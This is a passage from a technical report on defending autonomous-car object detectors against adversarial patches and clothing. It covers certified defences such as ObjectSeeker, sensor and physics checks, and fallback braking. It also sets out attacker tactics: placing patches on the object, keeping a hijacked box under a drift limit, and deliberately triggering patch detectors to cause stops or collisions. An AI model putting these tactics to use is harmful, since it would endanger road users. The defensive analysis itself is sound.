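In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested nine defences, including SAC, NAPGuard, Jedi and an adversarially trained detector, against a real adversarial shirt and trousers. Two people wore the clothes and turned in a circle in front of a camera. The clothes hid them from an undefended Faster R-CNN in 96.1% of images and from each defended version in more than 64.8%. An image counted as a success if no box with a score above 0.5 had an IoU above 0.5 with the person, so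 some of these images may still have contained a misplaced box that a car would brake for.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how well one defence, FNC, worked against larger patches. At the usual patch size, it kept average precision above 53%, compared with 37.3% without a defence. When the patch's sides were 50% longer, the defended and undefended detectors did not differ significantly. A defence tested at one patch size may therefore offer little protection at another.

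PBCAT was not among the nine, although three of its developers also worked on the clothing study. The adversarially trained detector in that study, apparently the same AdvOD model as in the table above, had an average precision of only 6.0% against the study's computer-generated pattern, compared with 30.5% in the table. PBCAT might also lose accuracy against this stronger pattern. In Li and colleagues' test with four videos of real clothes, PBCAT detected the people in most frames, but the patterns on those clothes were not designed to defeat it.

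### What does a certificate guarantee?

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within stated limits can defeat it on a given image. The proof holds even if the attacker knows the defence, but it does not cover attacks outside those limits. *LipSSD* describes certified defences for detectors as still at an early stage.

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) is one of the few defences that hold against an attacker who knows them and also work with complete detectors. It protects against a single patch that hides an object, and it doesn't require information about the patch's shape, size or position.

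The defence draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. Each line divides the image into two parts, and the defence covers each part in turn, which gives 120 partly covered images. It runs an ordinary detector on all of them and on the original. If a patch is on a pedestrian's legs, a line just above it lets the defence cover the whole patch and leave the head and chest visible, so the attacker has no influence on that image. The defence then combines the boxes from all the images and removes duplicates.

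The attacker might try to exploit the removal of duplicates by creating a false box that swallows the correct one. To rule this out, the program removes a box only if at least 60% of it lies inside a box of the same class from the original image. An object gets a certificate if, for every allowed patch position, at least one image without any visible part of the patch produces a box for which

(0.6 × area of the box − area of the box outside the object) / area of the object > T.

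Suppose the pedestrian's true box has an area of 4,000 pixels, and the detector finds the upper half, 2,000 pixels, with nothing outside the true box. The result is 0.6 × 2,000 / 4,000 = 0.3. Whatever the attacker does, some box in the final list will cover at least 30% of the pedestrian. In the main evaluation, T was 0, so covering any part of the object was enough. The box can be much larger than the pedestrian, so the certificate doesn't guarantee a correct position or size for the planner.

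The table shows the share of all objects that have a certificate when a square patch covers 1% of the image. The detector was YOLOR, a one-stage design, and both collections contain everyday photos.

| Position of the patch | PASCAL VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 58.9% | 41.5% |
| Close to the object | 46.7% | 28.8% |
| On the object | 18.0% | 15.5% |
| Objects found without an attack | 80% | 60% |

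A patch covering 1% of a 640 by 640 pixel image measures 64 by 64 pixels. The pedestrian in the earlier examples filled only 40 by 100 pixels, so such a patch could cover nearly two thirds of the pedestrian's box. This explains much of the low figure for patches on the object. An attacker can usually put the patch on the object, by wearing it or sticking it on a parked car, so 18.0% and 15.5% are the relevant figures for most of the attacks described so far.

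Larger patches reduced the protection further when they were on the object, but hardly affected it elsewhere, even when they covered 10% of the image. In a test with 200 images, 5.1% of objects were certified against two patches on the object, each covering 0.5% of the image. The certificate doesn't cover false objects, light that affects the whole image or changed pixels outside the patch.

Without an attack, the defence lowers average precision only slightly, from 94.3% to 92.9% on PASCAL VOC and from 70.3% to 69.3% on COCO. But it needs much more computing power, because it runs the detector 121 times on every camera image. Xiang and colleagues reached 25 images per second with eight graphics processors. At that rate, a car with eight cameras would need 64 processors.

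Zheng and colleagues included ObjectSeeker in their 2025 comparison. With YOLOv3 as the detector and a single patch on each image, average precision for people was 32.2% without a defence, 69.2% with ObjectSeeker and 87.4% with NutNet. Nobody has proved that NutNet would resist other patches, so an engineer has to choose between its higher measured precision, which a new attack could lower, and ObjectSeeker's guarantee for some of the objects.

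That guarantee is also less useful on the road, because calculating a certificate requires the object's true box, which developers have for their test images but the car does not have in traffic. A certified share of 18% means that 18% of the objects in a test collection are safe from the attack, but the car cannot work out whether the pedestrian in front of it would be.

Other research on certificates mostly deals with models that do not predict bounding boxes. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) certifies a model that lists the kinds of object in an image but not their locations, and reaches a certified average precision of 41.8% to 44.9% on COCO. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) certifies classifiers, including one for German traffic signs, against a patch occupying 2% of the image. To use such a classifier, a car would first have to find the sign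 and crop it from the camera image, and the certificate would not cover an attack on that step.

### Checks against time, physics, maps and other sensors

The car can also check whether a detection makes sense. The check takes little computing time if the object list is short, and it doesn't require the designer to know what a patch looks like.

A tracker stores earlier detections, so the software can mark a result as doubtful when a pedestrian disappears in the middle of the image with nothing passing in front of them. This check is useless if the patch has worked since the pedestrian came into view, because there is no earlier detection to compare with.

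A physical check tests size and movement. Suppose an attacker shows a pedestrian 60 centimetres tall on a screen 20 metres away. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the figure is 30 pixels tall, the same as a 1.7-metre person about 57 metres away. If the lidar measures 20 metres, the software can tell that the figure is too small, but a life-size image would pass this test.

Designers could set a limit of 2 metres per second on how fast a parked car may appear to drift sideways. In the earlier example of tracker hijacking, the attacker could move the car's box by 0.6 metres in one frame. At 30 frames per second, the limit reduces this to about 7 centimetres, so moving the box by one metre takes 15 frames instead of two. An attacker who knows the limit can stay below it, but has to control the box for much longer. A tighter limit would make the attack harder, but would also cause more false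 alarms when a real car swerves.

Map checks help mainly with fixed signs and can't show whether a pedestrian is real.

A second sensor is the most independent check, but one object can fool both sensors. *Novel Vulnerability Discoveries, Measurements, and Attack Designs for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Wang, 2024) describes a traffic cone whose shape was computed so that neither the camera detector nor the lidar detector of Baidu's Apollo recognised it. In a simulator, the car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. Comparing the two sensors would have raised no alarm, because both missed the cone. Hitting an ordinary cone does little damage, so the result matters mainly as evidence that sensors can agree and still be wrong.

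An infrared camera would not necessarily help either. Gupta and Passerone describe a patch by Wei and colleagues that hides pedestrians from visible-light and infrared detectors at the same time. However, it takes the attacker more effort to find one object that works on both kinds of sensor.

### What should the car do when it is in doubt?

Many of these checks can show that something is wrong but can't identify what is actually there. The car then needs a fallback for continuing safely with unreliable information.

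Slowing down is often the best first response to a doubtful object. A car that needs 16 metres to stop from 50 km/h needs less than 6 from 30 km/h. The lower speed also gives the detector more images of the object before the car reaches it. Slowing down gently puts the traffic behind at less risk than an emergency stop. If the driver behind reacts one second late but brakes in the same way, the gap shrinks by about 6 metres when both cars slow from 50 to 30 km/h, and by about 14 metres when both stop.

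A Level 3 car can hand control to a person, but if that person needs ten seconds to take over, the car travels 139 metres at 50 km/h before they do. That delay is acceptable when a camera has been unreliable for several minutes, but not when there may be a pedestrian 40 metres ahead. A Level 4 car must reach a safe stopping place by itself. Stopping in the lane may be reasonable on a quiet street but very dangerous on a motorway.

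The more false alarms a defence raises, the more often the car uses its fallback. DetectorGuard, an older certified defence, compares a conventional detector's boxes with a second estimate of where objects are. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), it raises an alert if the boxes don't account for all the objects in that estimate. In Xiang and colleagues' tests with YOLOR, it raised false alerts on 5.2% of the unaltered images in PASCAL VOC and 2.4% of those in COCO. At 30 frames per second, a 5.2% rate would mean more than one false alert a second.

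Waiting for five alerts in a row would almost eliminate false alarms if false alerts were independent, but they would tend to come in runs because consecutive images look alike. Waiting also delays the response to a real attack. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) identifies frequent use of the fallback as a general weakness of certified defences that only issue warnings.

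An attacker can exploit a defence that detects patches by triggering it on purpose. Hiding a pedestrian from a well-defended car may be difficult, but a conspicuous pattern that the defence recognises as a patch may be enough to make the car slow down or stop. The better the defence is at finding patches, the more reliably this works. The attacker could block a junction with stopped robotaxis, or cause a rear-end collision if the car responds with an emergency stop.

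False objects can have the same effect without triggering an alarm. Gupta and Passerone describe attacks that show pedestrians or vehicles on electronic displays to make cars brake. They also report an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which lidar detectors mistook 3D-printed shapes for vehicles. Requiring lidar to confirm an obstacle before an emergency stop would filter out a flat picture of a pedestrian, but not necessarily a 3D-printed shape.

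Designers can limit the damage by matching the car's response to the evidence. A suspected patch with no sign of an obstacle might justify slowing down, while an object that several sensors detect in the car's path justifies hard braking. The carmaker can also look for places where many of its cars slow down for no apparent reason, and send someone to check. It should be careful about telling the fleet to ignore alarms at such a place, because an attacker could provoke false alarms there until the carmaker switches off the protection, and then hide a real obstacle.
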